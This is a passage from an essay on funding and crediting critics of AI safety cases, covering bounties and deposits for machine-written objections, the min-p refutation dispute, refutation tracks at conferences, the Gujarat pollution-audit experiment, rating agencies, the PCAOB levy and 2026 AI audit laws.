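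Oyama and colleagues offer a more practical test. A rule has certainly helped if the money it saves exceeds the damage from one severe bug multiplied by the number of valid reports of severe bugs it has deterred. Suppose a filter saves $100,000 a year, and exposing a serious flaw in a safety case is worth $5 million to the public, as in the opening example. The filter passes only if it deters fewer than one report of such a flaw every 50 years. The test is deliberately strict because it assumes that every lost report leads to the full damage. A rule that fails may still be worthwhile, but the test shows why the organiser should be much more careful about discouraging experts than about wasting an adjudicator's time.

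### When a model writes the objections

Researchers have used language models to write defeaters for safety cases since at least 2024, the year of the GPT-4 Turbo study mentioned earlier. That model is now old, so an organiser can't use the study to estimate how many of a current model's objections an independent adjudicator would uphold.

Liu and colleagues found that, after adjusting for project and date, bug reports involving AI were more complete than others but no more likely to be valid. Having AI write the report made no clear difference to its validity. Reports in which AI had helped reproduce the bug had more than twice the odds of being valid, though this may be because better reporters use AI in this way. Maintainers rejected 24% of the AI-made reproductions, compared with 5% of others, but the sample included only 34 made by AI.

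Liu and colleagues then submitted 53 reports of bugs that AI had found, after people had rerun each test and reviewed the findings. By the time of writing, maintainers had accepted 37 and rejected two, and most of the rest were undecided. That is a very good record, but each bug came with a test anyone could run. An objection to an inference has no such test, so someone has to read it and judge whether it is right.

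Suppose a model writes 500 objections to a safety case for $1 each, and five of them describe different Grade B flaws. Judging each objection takes two hours at $150 an hour. If a challenger submits all 500 without a deposit, the organiser pays $150,000 for judging and $125,000 in bounties, while the challenger has spent $500 and left all the analysis to the model.

The organiser could run the model itself, which would save the bounties but leave it with $150,000 of judging. If a challenger instead picks out the five good objections and submits only those, the organiser pays $125,000 in bounties and $1,500 for judging. This is cheaper than judging the whole pile, so a bounty can be worth paying even when objections cost almost nothing to write. But the organiser is then paying for the sorting and the evidence, and should make sure it gets both.

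A $1,000 deposit discourages unsorted submissions fairly well. A challenger who submits all 500 objections would lose $495,000 in deposits to win $125,000, so they would have to sort the objections first. Nobody has to prove who or what wrote them. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* similarly makes researchers responsible for the quality of their reports, whether a person or a tool wrote the first draft. This is more sensible than banning AI, since a good objection is just as valid if a model generated it.

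Using another model to sort the submissions is cheaper still, but it may not be reliable. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge whether each report in a test set from HackerOne was valid. It recognised 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. If ten of 100 submissions were valid, a filter with those rates would pass about nine of them, along with about 65 invalid ones. The adjudicator would have about a quarter less to read but would miss about one valid submission in eleven.

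A much smaller model that Zheng and colleagues had trained on past reports did better, recognising 96% of valid reports and 43% of invalid ones. Giving the large models a list of common reasons for rejection also helped, at least for the one kind of vulnerability the researchers tested. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may be better judges. An organiser could test one on old submissions with known verdicts, and should initially use it only to decide which submissions the adjudicator reads first.

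Paying only the first person to report a flaw also favours machine-written submissions, because a program can submit a one-line version of every likely objection within minutes of a safety case's publication. A challenger who spends three weeks developing one of those objections into a proper argument then receives nothing. The organiser could instead collect submissions for a month and pay for the best-supported report of each flaw. Reports of dangerous flaws should still go to the developer at once, with payment decided later.

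A developer could avoid much of this by having a model attack its safety case before publication and answering whatever the model finds. But the rule for flaws the developer has already listed should still apply, so the developer could not reject every later submission by publishing 500 machine-written doubts without answering them.

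## Giving critics academic and professional credit

When Nextcloud stopped paying for bug reports, it kept crediting people who sent valid ones. Credit costs an organiser very little, and a young researcher may value it more than a bounty, because papers and citations help people get jobs. In machine learning, though, a paper that proposes a new method usually earns much more credit than one showing that the method doesn't work.

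### The case against min-p

A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word from a list of candidates, each with a probability. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2025) proposed a rule called min-p, which drops any candidate that is much less probable than the most likely one. If the cut-off is a tenth and the most likely word has a probability of 60%, min-p drops every word below 6%. They claimed that this produced better and more varied text than older rules. Their paper had the 18th-highest score among submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and the score earned it an Oral, an honour for roughly the top 1%.

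A doctoral student at Stanford spent three months trying to improve on min-p. He began to suspect he could make any rule look best by choosing which results to present. He and his labmate Rylan Schaeffer began checking the evidence in the min-p paper.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) report that Nguyen and colleagues had asked people to score text from three rules but left one of the older rules, and with it a third of the scores, out of their paper. The critics noticed because the data were public. Nguyen and colleagues had also claimed that min-p beat its rival "across all settings", but they had pooled the settings and run a single test. When the critics ran twelve separate tests on the settings meant to produce varied text, min-p was significantly better in five, and in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. They also found that,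 with equal tuning, all the rules scored about the same on school maths problems, although min-p did better with two models in a rerun.

These experiments took about 6,000 hours on specialised processors, or $12,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. In response, Nguyen and colleagues restored the missing scores, ran a new human study and withdrew a claim that projects using min-p had 1.1 million stars (a kind of bookmark) on the software site GitHub. They stood by their main conclusions, and the paper remained an Oral. The critics wrote to ICLR's programme chairs, who told them to post a comment on the review website.

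The critics have not managed to publish their refutation at a conference. Schaeffer (2026) reports in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy* that reviewers rejected it more than once, and that one objected to "going after" a single paper. The critics then added a second target and proposed general standards for such experiments. At ICML 2026, another leading conference, a reviewer said the standards were "largely well known" and gave the paper one out of four for originality. The paper also went to ethics review over possible "insinuations of misconduct".

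This is the critic's account, and the reviewers might give a different one. The reviewer may well have been right that the standards were familiar, but the originality score is still revealing because a correction can be valuable without being original.

The evidence on hiring is anecdotal. In a blog post accompanying the critique, Schaeffer (2025) wrote that questioning published work has "almost no personal upside", and he hesitated to thank his helpers by name. As a beginner, he failed to reproduce some celebrated results, and his adviser threw him out of the lab before he submitted a refutation. After the refutation appeared, more than a dozen people told him privately that they had also failed to reproduce the results. He went on to do research at Stanford, so criticism does not always end a career, but critics who had to leave research are less likely to write about it. Critics of AI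 safety claims also risk offending potential employers.

### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proposed that the main machine learning conferences each open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers in this field publish mostly at conferences, which generally have no editorial board to remove a flawed paper and no way to attach a correction to it. They modeled the proposal on a datasets track that NeurIPS, one of the main conferences, created in 2021 because people who built datasets, like critics, got too little credit.

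Researchers could submit critiques of their own papers or other people's. Failed reproductions would qualify, and so would objections to results that do reproduce. For example, several papers predicted that AI models would rapidly degrade if developers trained them on the output of earlier models. Critics, including some of the proposal's authors, showed that these papers assumed developers would discard all their older data. Models trained on a mixture of real and machine-made data degraded little or not at all. The critics' objection is an undercutting defeater because the experiments were sound but did not support the prediction about real models.

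Schaeffer and colleagues want reviewers to judge critiques by four criteria. A critique should be rigorous, with evidence that reviewers can check. It should be substantive, which rules out nitpicking and papers solely about who deserves credit for an idea. It should be constructive, criticising the research and not the people who did it. It should also be significant, which depends on how influential the target is and how much the critique changes the field's understanding.

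Reviewers might also check that the original authors knew about the objections and had a chance to answer them. The authors could reply, and would probably have some special role in the review. The conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper. Such a link would have helped readers of a 2014 paper on the Doc2Vec method. The paper has nearly 14,000 citations, and one of its two authors has publicly said that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

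The proposal suggests a pilot but has few formal rules about matters such as length, deadlines or who decides when the two sides disagree. It offers the min-p critique as a sample submission. Three of its five main examples of contested research involve critiques by its own authors, who therefore have relevant experience and something to gain from the track.

They complain that reviewers connected with a criticised paper are not neutral, yet their plan has the paper's own authors take part in the review. It would be better to let the authors reply but not give them a vote.

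One of three objections Schaeffer and colleagues consider is that important critiques can already get into the main conferences. Some do, such as an award-winning 2021 paper that re-examined more than 16 prominent studies and concluded that many of the methods were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. But we can learn little from these successes about the critiques nobody writes. One researcher found that a new training method looked good only because its inventors had badly tuned the method they compared it with. He reported this on Twitter and never wrote a paper, because he thought the field would not value one.

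Another objection is that the track would attract frivolous or hostile submissions, which the criteria and the authors' replies are meant to prevent. The last objection is that refutations can be wrong. The critics of one method for making image classifiers harder to fool found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest several rounds of discussion between critics and reviewers, which seems sensible but would be hard to fit into a conference timetable.

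Reviewers of the min-p critique added that nobody should single out one paper, and that the critique belonged at a workshop or reproducibility event. A survey of twenty papers does tell us more about a common mistake than a detailed attack on one. But the objection to singling out one paper is weak for safety cases, because people who rely on a particular safety case need to know whether it is sound. Corrections sent to a smaller venue also reach fewer people than the mistake did.

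### Where critics can publish now

NeurIPS held a panel on the proposal in 2025, but no major machine learning conference appears to have adopted it by late 2026. The closest thing is a reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026, which the conference created by absorbing the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge.

Joelle Pineau started the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018 as an invitation to pick a published paper and try to reproduce it. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the organisers gradually raised the rewards for taking part. They published the early papers in a specialist journal, moved to the better-known *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in 2023, and held their first in-person conference at Princeton in 2025.

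The new track is less ambitious than the Refutations and Critiques track that Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. A paper must first pass peer review at TMLR, and it counts as a TMLR paper, not a NeurIPS one. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* doesn't mention a reply by the original authors or a link from the original paper. But the new track welcomes careful confirmations, which the Refutations and Critiques track would have had little reason to accept.

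The track may not help critics of safety cases. It accepts studies of work published in top machine learning conferences and journals since 2025, so a critique of a safety case that a company has published only on its own website does not seem to qualify.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried a much faster approach in the summer of 2026. Participants used AI agents to reproduce papers from ICML 2026, and an automated judge checked their reports. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $4,000 in computing credit to the best entrants and a certificate to anyone with at least one verified report.

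| Outlet | Output | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge | Eight editions since 2018 | Official NeurIPS track in 2026 |
| TMLR | At least two reproducibility certificates in one week of May 2026 | Peer-reviewed journal |
| ML Retrospectives | Workshops at ICML and NeurIPS in 2020 | Invited authors to reassess their own papers |
| *Distill*, an online journal | One of its critiques has 2% as many citations as its target | Respected, but less visible than the big conferences |
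| Public comments at ICLR | Open to researchers during review | No expert check and few readers |
| Hugging Face's event | 6,816 reports on 2,226 papers in 19 days | Automated judge |

In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 51% of the papers examined had at least one verified claim and 23% had at least one falsified or contested claim. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. One participant, commenting on Hugging Face, counted 405 claims that the same judge had marked as verified in one report and falsified in another. The participant told a rival that the judge had marked 142 of the rival's 267 falsified claims as verified in another report.

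Some of these conflicts may be legitimate, since a claim can hold in one test and fail in another. But an employer could not learn much from a list of 267 falsified claims if more than half had also been upheld in other tests. Credit for criticism is useful only if a competent judge has reviewed the criticism.

### Whether refutations change what people believe

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, 2021) compares citations of papers from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than papers that replicated, and this difference did not change after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed papers mentioned the failure.

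Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to more interesting results, which would also explain why those results get so many citations. People can cite a paper without believing it, but anyone who heard about a failed study through these later citations would usually not have learned that it had failed.

Schaeffer argues that the claims about min-p spread in the same way. A prize-winning NeurIPS 2025 paper found that language models tend to give very similar answers, even when they used min-p. It concluded that changing how models pick words was not enough and that developers had to change their training. If min-p never made text more varied, this experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The min-p critique came out in June, after NeurIPS had received that year's submissions, so we can't blame those researchers for ignoring it.

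A safety case supports a decision by a few identifiable people, so it is easier to make sure they see a refutation than it is with the thousands of possible readers of a scientific paper. The organiser can send the decision-makers the ruling and require a written answer before they rely on the claim again. The critic then has a result to show an employer, even if nobody ever cites the work.

### Credit for correcting one's own work

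Developers' own employees will sometimes be the first to notice a flaw in a published safety claim, and they need a reason to report it. The Ctrl-Z Award gives $2,500 to scientists who find a substantial error in their own published work and take steps to correct it. According to Retraction Watch's *The Ctrl-Z Award*, staff of research-focused companies are eligible, but people cannot nominate themselves.

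The Center for Scientific Integrity (2026) announced the first winners in August. One of them, Alyssa Smith, was a doctoral student looking for a job when she found on social media that her paper had a small mathematical mistake. While correcting it, she discovered a fatal error in the code that had collected the data. A new analysis supported her original findings, but the changes were so extensive that the journal had to retract the paper. She is now an assistant professor.

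The other winner, Kate Laskowski, retracted three papers after finding that a collaborator had fabricated data. She investigated thoroughly and announced the first retraction publicly. But she began only after someone alerted her to duplicate values in one dataset, and the award has no category for people who find problems in others' work. An award for safety claims could honour both the person who reported the flaw and the person who admitted it.

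The centre says that researchers who correct their own work rarely suffer for it. If so, the award is mainly useful for reassuring people who expect to suffer. The winners can't tell us whether the centre is right, because the judges chose among people who had already come forward. An employee who retracts a safety claim a week before a launch has more to fear than a scientist who corrects a flawed paper. An award of $2,500 would do little to protect that employee, though a promotion would do more.

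### How credit can distort criticism

A critic who wants citations has reason to attack famous papers. If every critique received 2% as many citations as its target, as the one in *Distill* did, a critique of a paper with 5,000 citations would get 100, while a critique of a paper with 50 would get one. The significance criterion in the 2025 proposal also rewards critics for choosing influential targets. But a little-read safety case may support the release of a dangerous model, so a scheme for safety claims should measure significance by the decision that depends on the claim.

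Critics also have reason to exaggerate. In June 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues called the GitHub figures "unsubstantiated". One of the researchers behind min-p had searched the site for "min-p", a search that also returns many projects that don't use it. By April 2026, Schaeffer was calling the same figures "fabricated", though a careless search doesn't show that anyone made them up.

The critics also claim that min-p does not make text more varied, which goes beyond their evidence. They showed that the original data didn't support the claim of consistent superiority, and the new human study provided little support for min-p. But their largest experiment measured accuracy on maths problems, not variety. An adjudicator should not credit critics with refuting a claim if they have shown only that it lacks support.

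Preregistration can reduce exaggeration. Before running a test, the critic publishes the claim, the method and what result would count against the claim. For the multi-day claim, the critic might register the same ten-task test that could settle a bet on it. A journal could then agree to publish the paper whatever the result, which would also make careful confirmations worth doing. If the model failed all ten tasks, the critic would still have a paper and the public would have better evidence for the claim.

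Preregistration would also have strengthened the min-p critique. The critics tested only half of the settings in the human study. They had good reasons, including advice from one of the original authors, but a sceptic could still wonder whether they chose those settings after seeing the results.

Registering a critique in advance works less well for objections to an inference in a safety case, because critics usually find those by reading the case and can't describe them beforehand. They could instead register which parts of the case they will examine, then report on all of them, including any in which they find no flaws.

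A right of reply protects the developer from exaggeration and can also help the critic. One reviewer kept urging the min-p critics to contact the original authors. The critics had already met them twice, and the reviewer conceded that he or she would have dropped the point if told earlier. Requiring critics to state when they contacted the developer, and what the developer answered, would have settled this at once. The developer might have 30 days to reply, and the journal should print the reply beside the critique. If the developer misses the deadline, the journal should publish the critique anyway, since otherwise a developer could block it by not replying.

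### A public record when the evidence is secret

The min-p critics found the missing scores because anyone could download them. A challenger who found the same kind of problem in a developer's confidential test data might be unable to publish it, and would then have nothing to show a university or a future employer.

An organiser could solve part of this problem with a public register. An invented entry might read: "Challenger: J. Okafor. Claim: version 2 of the model cannot complete multi-day tasks unaided. Step attacked: the inference from test tasks to real work. Ruling: Grade B. Developer's response: narrowed the claim. Full report due in twelve months." An employer could learn from this what the challenger had achieved, and none of it would help an attacker. The challenger's contract would have to permit the entry from the start, because a developer is unlikely to agree to it after a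 ruling against its claim.

The register should include searches that found nothing and list the parts of the case each challenger examined. It also needs a category for safety claims too vague to test, because a challenger who shows that a claim has this defect deserves credit. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in 2020 that the inventors of InstaHide, a method for protecting training data, called it private without defining the word, so nobody could write a paper claiming to break it.

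Readers of the register also need some assurance that the secret report exists and hasn't changed. The challenger can publish a cryptographic hash of the report, a short code computed from the file. Nobody can feasibly produce a different file with the same code, so when the report is published, anyone can check that it is the one the adjudicator read.

A hash doesn't show whether a report is good, so at least one independent expert should read the full report and sign the entry. The expert could later give the challenger a reference, much as supervisors do for scientists who have done classified research. Academic hiring committees may still prefer ordinary papers. A journal could help by giving each entry its own citable record and publishing the full report once the secrecy period ends. ERROR hopes to give its reviewers citable records through its new journal.

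## Who should fund the challengers

A public register can show that a challenger did good work, but someone still has to fund the reading fees, bounties and prizes that pay for four months of it. The developer is the obvious candidate because it has the money and made the claim. Whether developer funding is a bad idea depends on what else the developer controls.

A developer can pay for a review directly, by hiring a consultant it likes, or indirectly, through a tax that a public body spends on a reviewer the developer has never met. Such arrangements differ in who supplies the money, who picks the challenger, who sets the fee and who can end the contract. In an issuer-pays arrangement, the organisation under review chooses and pays its reviewer, and can usually replace them. In a levy-funded arrangement, compulsory industry charges go into a pool that an independent body spends on reviewers.

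A developer's power to end a reviewer's contract can discourage the reviewer from reporting flaws, even if the fee doesn't depend on the findings and nobody offers a bribe. Suppose a reviewer makes a profit of $20,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the job for five more years. The reviewer thinks that reporting an embarrassing Grade B flaw would raise the chance of losing the job by 50 percentage points, which is an expected loss of $50,000. The Grade B bounty is $25,000, so the reviewer would do better financially by keeping quiet.

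### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these decisions comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations, calls it the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation.

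Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the regulator. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have been taking the measurements.

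The researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor it could not dismiss. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough for real measurements and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.

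In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges checked plants in both systems. In the old system, auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust from the boiler), but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, presumably because readings far below it would have attracted more attention.

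| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms often worked in both systems at once, and those that did reported more violations at the plants in the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. How honestly a firm reported depended on who paid it and who might check its work.

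Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. This estimate is less secure than the one for false reports because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

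Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but when readings were over ten times the limit, it imposed or threatened one of these penalties more than 70% of the time. So honest reports mattered most to plants that had reason to fear a penalty. Similarly, an honest review of a safety case will change little if nobody stops a launch because of it.

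The experiment doesn't show which part of the package caused the improvement, which matters because a central pool is much harder to set up than a few spot checks. Every plant in the new system got the whole package, and the sample was too small to test the parts separately, but there are two clues. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once, so another change that year could explain the jump. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at one of their plants also reported more accurately at plants in the old system, perhaps because they now expected checks there too.

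Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants can still choose their auditors, they can shop for a lenient one even when a pool pays a fixed fee. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Back-checks do little while a reputation for leniency still brings in clients, and random assignment does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason not to expect the full effect from copying one part.

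The researchers had raised the money in the pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test a levy. Gujarat came closer to testing one in 2015, when it adopted the reforms statewide. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns the auditors at random and plants pay a fixed cost. J-PAL, the research network that Duflo and colleagues belong to, doesn't give a measured effect for the statewide reforms.

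A second engineer can check an auditor's smokestack reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure whether an inference in a safety case is sound. The organiser would therefore have to base any accuracy pay on the substitutes described earlier, such as planted flaws and second reviews of the same part. Learning an AI system also takes longer than sampling a drain, so assigning a reviewer to a developer for two or three years seems better than drawing a new one each time. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

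### When bond issuers began to pay

Gujarat's auditors worked for small and medium-sized plants, and few outsiders had heard of them. A famous reviewer might behave better because it has a reputation to protect. Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, are a good test of this.

The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds before and after S&P's change. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P on average. Once S&P charged issuers too, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came in bonds where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as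 those likely to bring in larger fees.

This is fairly strong evidence that payment affected the ratings, because Moody's provides a comparison over the same years. It doesn't show whose ratings were more accurate, since S&P may have been too harsh before 1974.

Two other studies summarised by Duflo and colleagues support the same conclusion. One compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The other examined one agency's ratings of bundled debt. The team that monitored old ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business, and disagreements between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

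Reputation gives rating agencies some reason to be accurate, but it did not stop them from giving top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The standard argument for relying on it is that an agency that inflates its ratings will eventually lose the trust that makes them worth buying. Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also think a market with a few large reviewers gives each one more reason to protect its name, but the rating agencies were already in such a market. Reputation also works only when mistakes come to light, and a false safety claim, unlike a bond default, may go unnoticed for years.

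Charging investors doesn't remove every conflict either. An insurer that already owns a bond may want a high rating, because regulators let it hold less capital against highly rated bonds, while a fund that has bet against the bond wants a low one. If an AI developer's customers paid for reviews, those that had already built products on the model would have mixed feelings about a Grade A flaw, and the developer's rivals would welcome one.

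Using both developers' own reviewers and challengers who take no money from developers may work better than choosing between them. Han Xia (2014) found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to its credit risk after Egan-Jones, a small investor-paid agency, began rating it. A few independent challengers could likewise make developers' reviewers more careful, since missing a flaw is more embarrassing when someone else is likely to publish it.

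### A levy that already exists

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It gets most of its money from a compulsory "accounting support fee".

The board sets a budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has to approve. It then divides the fee among listed companies in proportion to their average market value over the previous year, exempting the smallest. Brokers and dealers have also paid a share since 2011. Auditors may not sign a clean opinion for a company that is behind on its payments, so companies pay. The board spends the money, and the SEC appoints the board's members.

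Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors under this arrangement, although people sometimes cite the fee as an alternative to issuer-pays auditing. The fee pays for inspectors who re-examine a selection of the audits, much as the engineering colleges re-measured a selection of chimneys. The auditors still have a conflict of interest, but the inspections are meant to make giving in to it riskier. This is encouraging for AI because a fee that pays only for back-checks can be small. However, the evidence from Gujarat suggests that back-checks will be weaker if the reviewer still needs the client's goodwill.

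The law also sends the PCAOB's fines to a scholarship fund for accounting students, so the board can't balance its budget by fining more auditors.

Compulsory funding can still be lost. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after a procedural ruling.

### An invented levy on AI developers

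Suppose five developers are large enough to owe a levy, and the law sets the pool at $20 million a year. Each developer pays in proportion to its AI revenue.

| Developer | AI revenue | Levy | Levy if A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $10 million | – |
| B | $30 billion | $6 million | $12 million |
| C | $15 billion | $3 million | $6 million |
| D | $4 billion | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |
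| E | $1 billion | $0.2 million | $0.4 million |

The levy takes 0.02% of revenue, a negligible amount for any company paying it. If running the scheme costs $4 million and a full review costs $200,000, including computing and adjudication, the pool pays for 80 reviews a year. That is far more outside scrutiny than safety cases have had so far, so money is plainly not the obstacle.

**Dependence on few payers** is the most obvious weakness. The PCAOB has thousands of payers and can lose any one of them with little effect, but A provides half of this pool. If A moves out of the law's reach, or refuses to pay and spends two years in court, the organiser has to either double everyone else's bill or, because running costs stay the same, cut the reviews from 80 to 30. Fixing the total levy, as the PCAOB does, keeps the reviews funded but gives the other four payers a reason to campaign against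 the levy. A reserve equal to two years' spending would help, and the organiser could build it before commissioning many reviews.

**The wrong measure of size** is harder to fix. Revenue shows which developers can afford to pay, but it is a poor guide to which are doing something dangerous. E might have the riskiest model of the five and contribute 1% of the money. That matters less than it seems, provided the organiser spends according to risk and not according to who paid. Revenue from AI is also hard to separate out at a company that sells advertising, phones and cloud computing, and its accountants will choose the estimate that reduces its contribution. Charging by the amount of computing used in training would follow risk a little better. The charge should not be based on the number of safety claims published, since developers would respond by publishing fewer.

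**Capture of the pool** means that the payers come to control the body that spends their money. This can happen without any misconduct. The body needs people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work or have worked for A or B, so it will seem reasonable to give the companies a few seats on the board. If votes were proportional to payments, A and B together would have 80% of them. A captured levy may be worse than open issuer-pays, because readers will trust a reviewer from a pool they believe is independent.

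The law should therefore fix the budget for several years at a time and keep the payers off the board. A lottery among qualified reviewers should choose who examines which case, but this works only if there are enough reviewers. In Gujarat the researchers could draw on several dozen audit firms. If only twelve organisations can review a frontier safety case, and five of them have recently worked for A, only seven can enter the draw for A's cases. The pool might have to spend its first few years training reviewers.

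The body could also be too ready to find flaws. If it has to justify its budget every year, it will want to find them, because a published list of Grade A rulings is a good argument for more money. Keeping adjudication separate from the pool would reduce this temptation.

### What the new AI laws do with the money

No government charges AI developers a levy to pay for challengers in this way. The audit laws passed in 2026 mostly follow the issuer-pays model, with some conditions.

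An Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, a requirement that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls unique to the state. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its payment, which may not depend on the audit's results.

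Those rules are sensible, but they still let the developer choose the auditor, negotiate the fee and hire someone else next year. The reviewer in the opening example would have complied with all the rules while keeping quiet about a Grade B flaw to protect future contracts.

An earlier, engrossed text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains a better protection. It requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and to send the redacted copy to the state. The developer can still drop an auditor it dislikes, but it has to publish the redacted report first. The auditor also gets unredacted materials, although the developer may restrict copying and note-taking.

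The audit is narrower in scope than a challenger's review would be. The auditor assesses whether the developer complied with the act, including by following its own safety framework, and whether its internal controls work. A developer could follow its framework fully and still draw a bad inference from its tests. Few of the DeepMind findings discussed earlier would clearly belong in an audit report.

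Illinois has also come close to creating a levy that could fund challengers, though its fees are meant for other costs. Under the same bill, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model in the state from 2027. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. FMG Law's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes proportional fees intended to cover the cost of administering and enforcing the act. Since the state would already have a list of payers and a way to charge them, it could add the cost of back-checking a few audits a year with few new arrangements.

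California chose to certify reviewers. SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls this a first-in-the-nation framework. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire one of these organizations. A developer may still want to, because an audit that met the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues the developer over harm from its AI.

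The organisations may accept payment from the developers they assess "at reasonable market rates", as long as it doesn't depend on the results. But market rates can be too low, as in Gujarat, where the rate was 24,000 rupees because many buyers wanted a signature rather than a measurement. If developers choose the reviewers, competition can push the price of an AI audit below the cost of a good one, and a reviewer who charges enough to do the work properly will look unreasonable. The agency should estimate what a proper review costs and treat a much lower price as a warning.

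California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 2029 and lets people report misconduct by anyone on it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that the auditors fund the registry through annual fees, and that from 2029 nobody may sell an audit covered by the law without registering. The bill became weaker before it reached the governor. An earlier version stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version, according to the official digest, stops them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

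| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Who picks the reviewer | Who sets the fee | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Plant and auditor | Plant |
| Gujarat experiment | Research pool | Lottery | Researchers | Researchers or regulator |
| PCAOB inspections | Levy on companies and brokers | PCAOB | PCAOB, with SEC approval | Congress |
| Illinois audits | Developer | Developer | Developer and auditor | Developer, which must then hire another |
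| California SB 813 | Usually the developer | Developer, from a certified list | Market | Developer |

The voluntary commitments give developers even more control. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company that no longer wants its auditor can drop the auditor and leave the accord.

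OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors protect unfavourable findings from deletion, which is valuable. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and Apollo's placement inside the company lasts four months. Apollo will need OpenAI's agreement to stay longer, no matter who pays for the placement.

Some evaluators have set their own funding rules. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Developers therefore can't withhold a fee from METR, but they can still withhold access. Losing access to the next model would end an evaluator's work almost as surely as losing a contract, so a promise of continued access, whatever the findings, would protect METR more than extra money would.

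### Donors and governments

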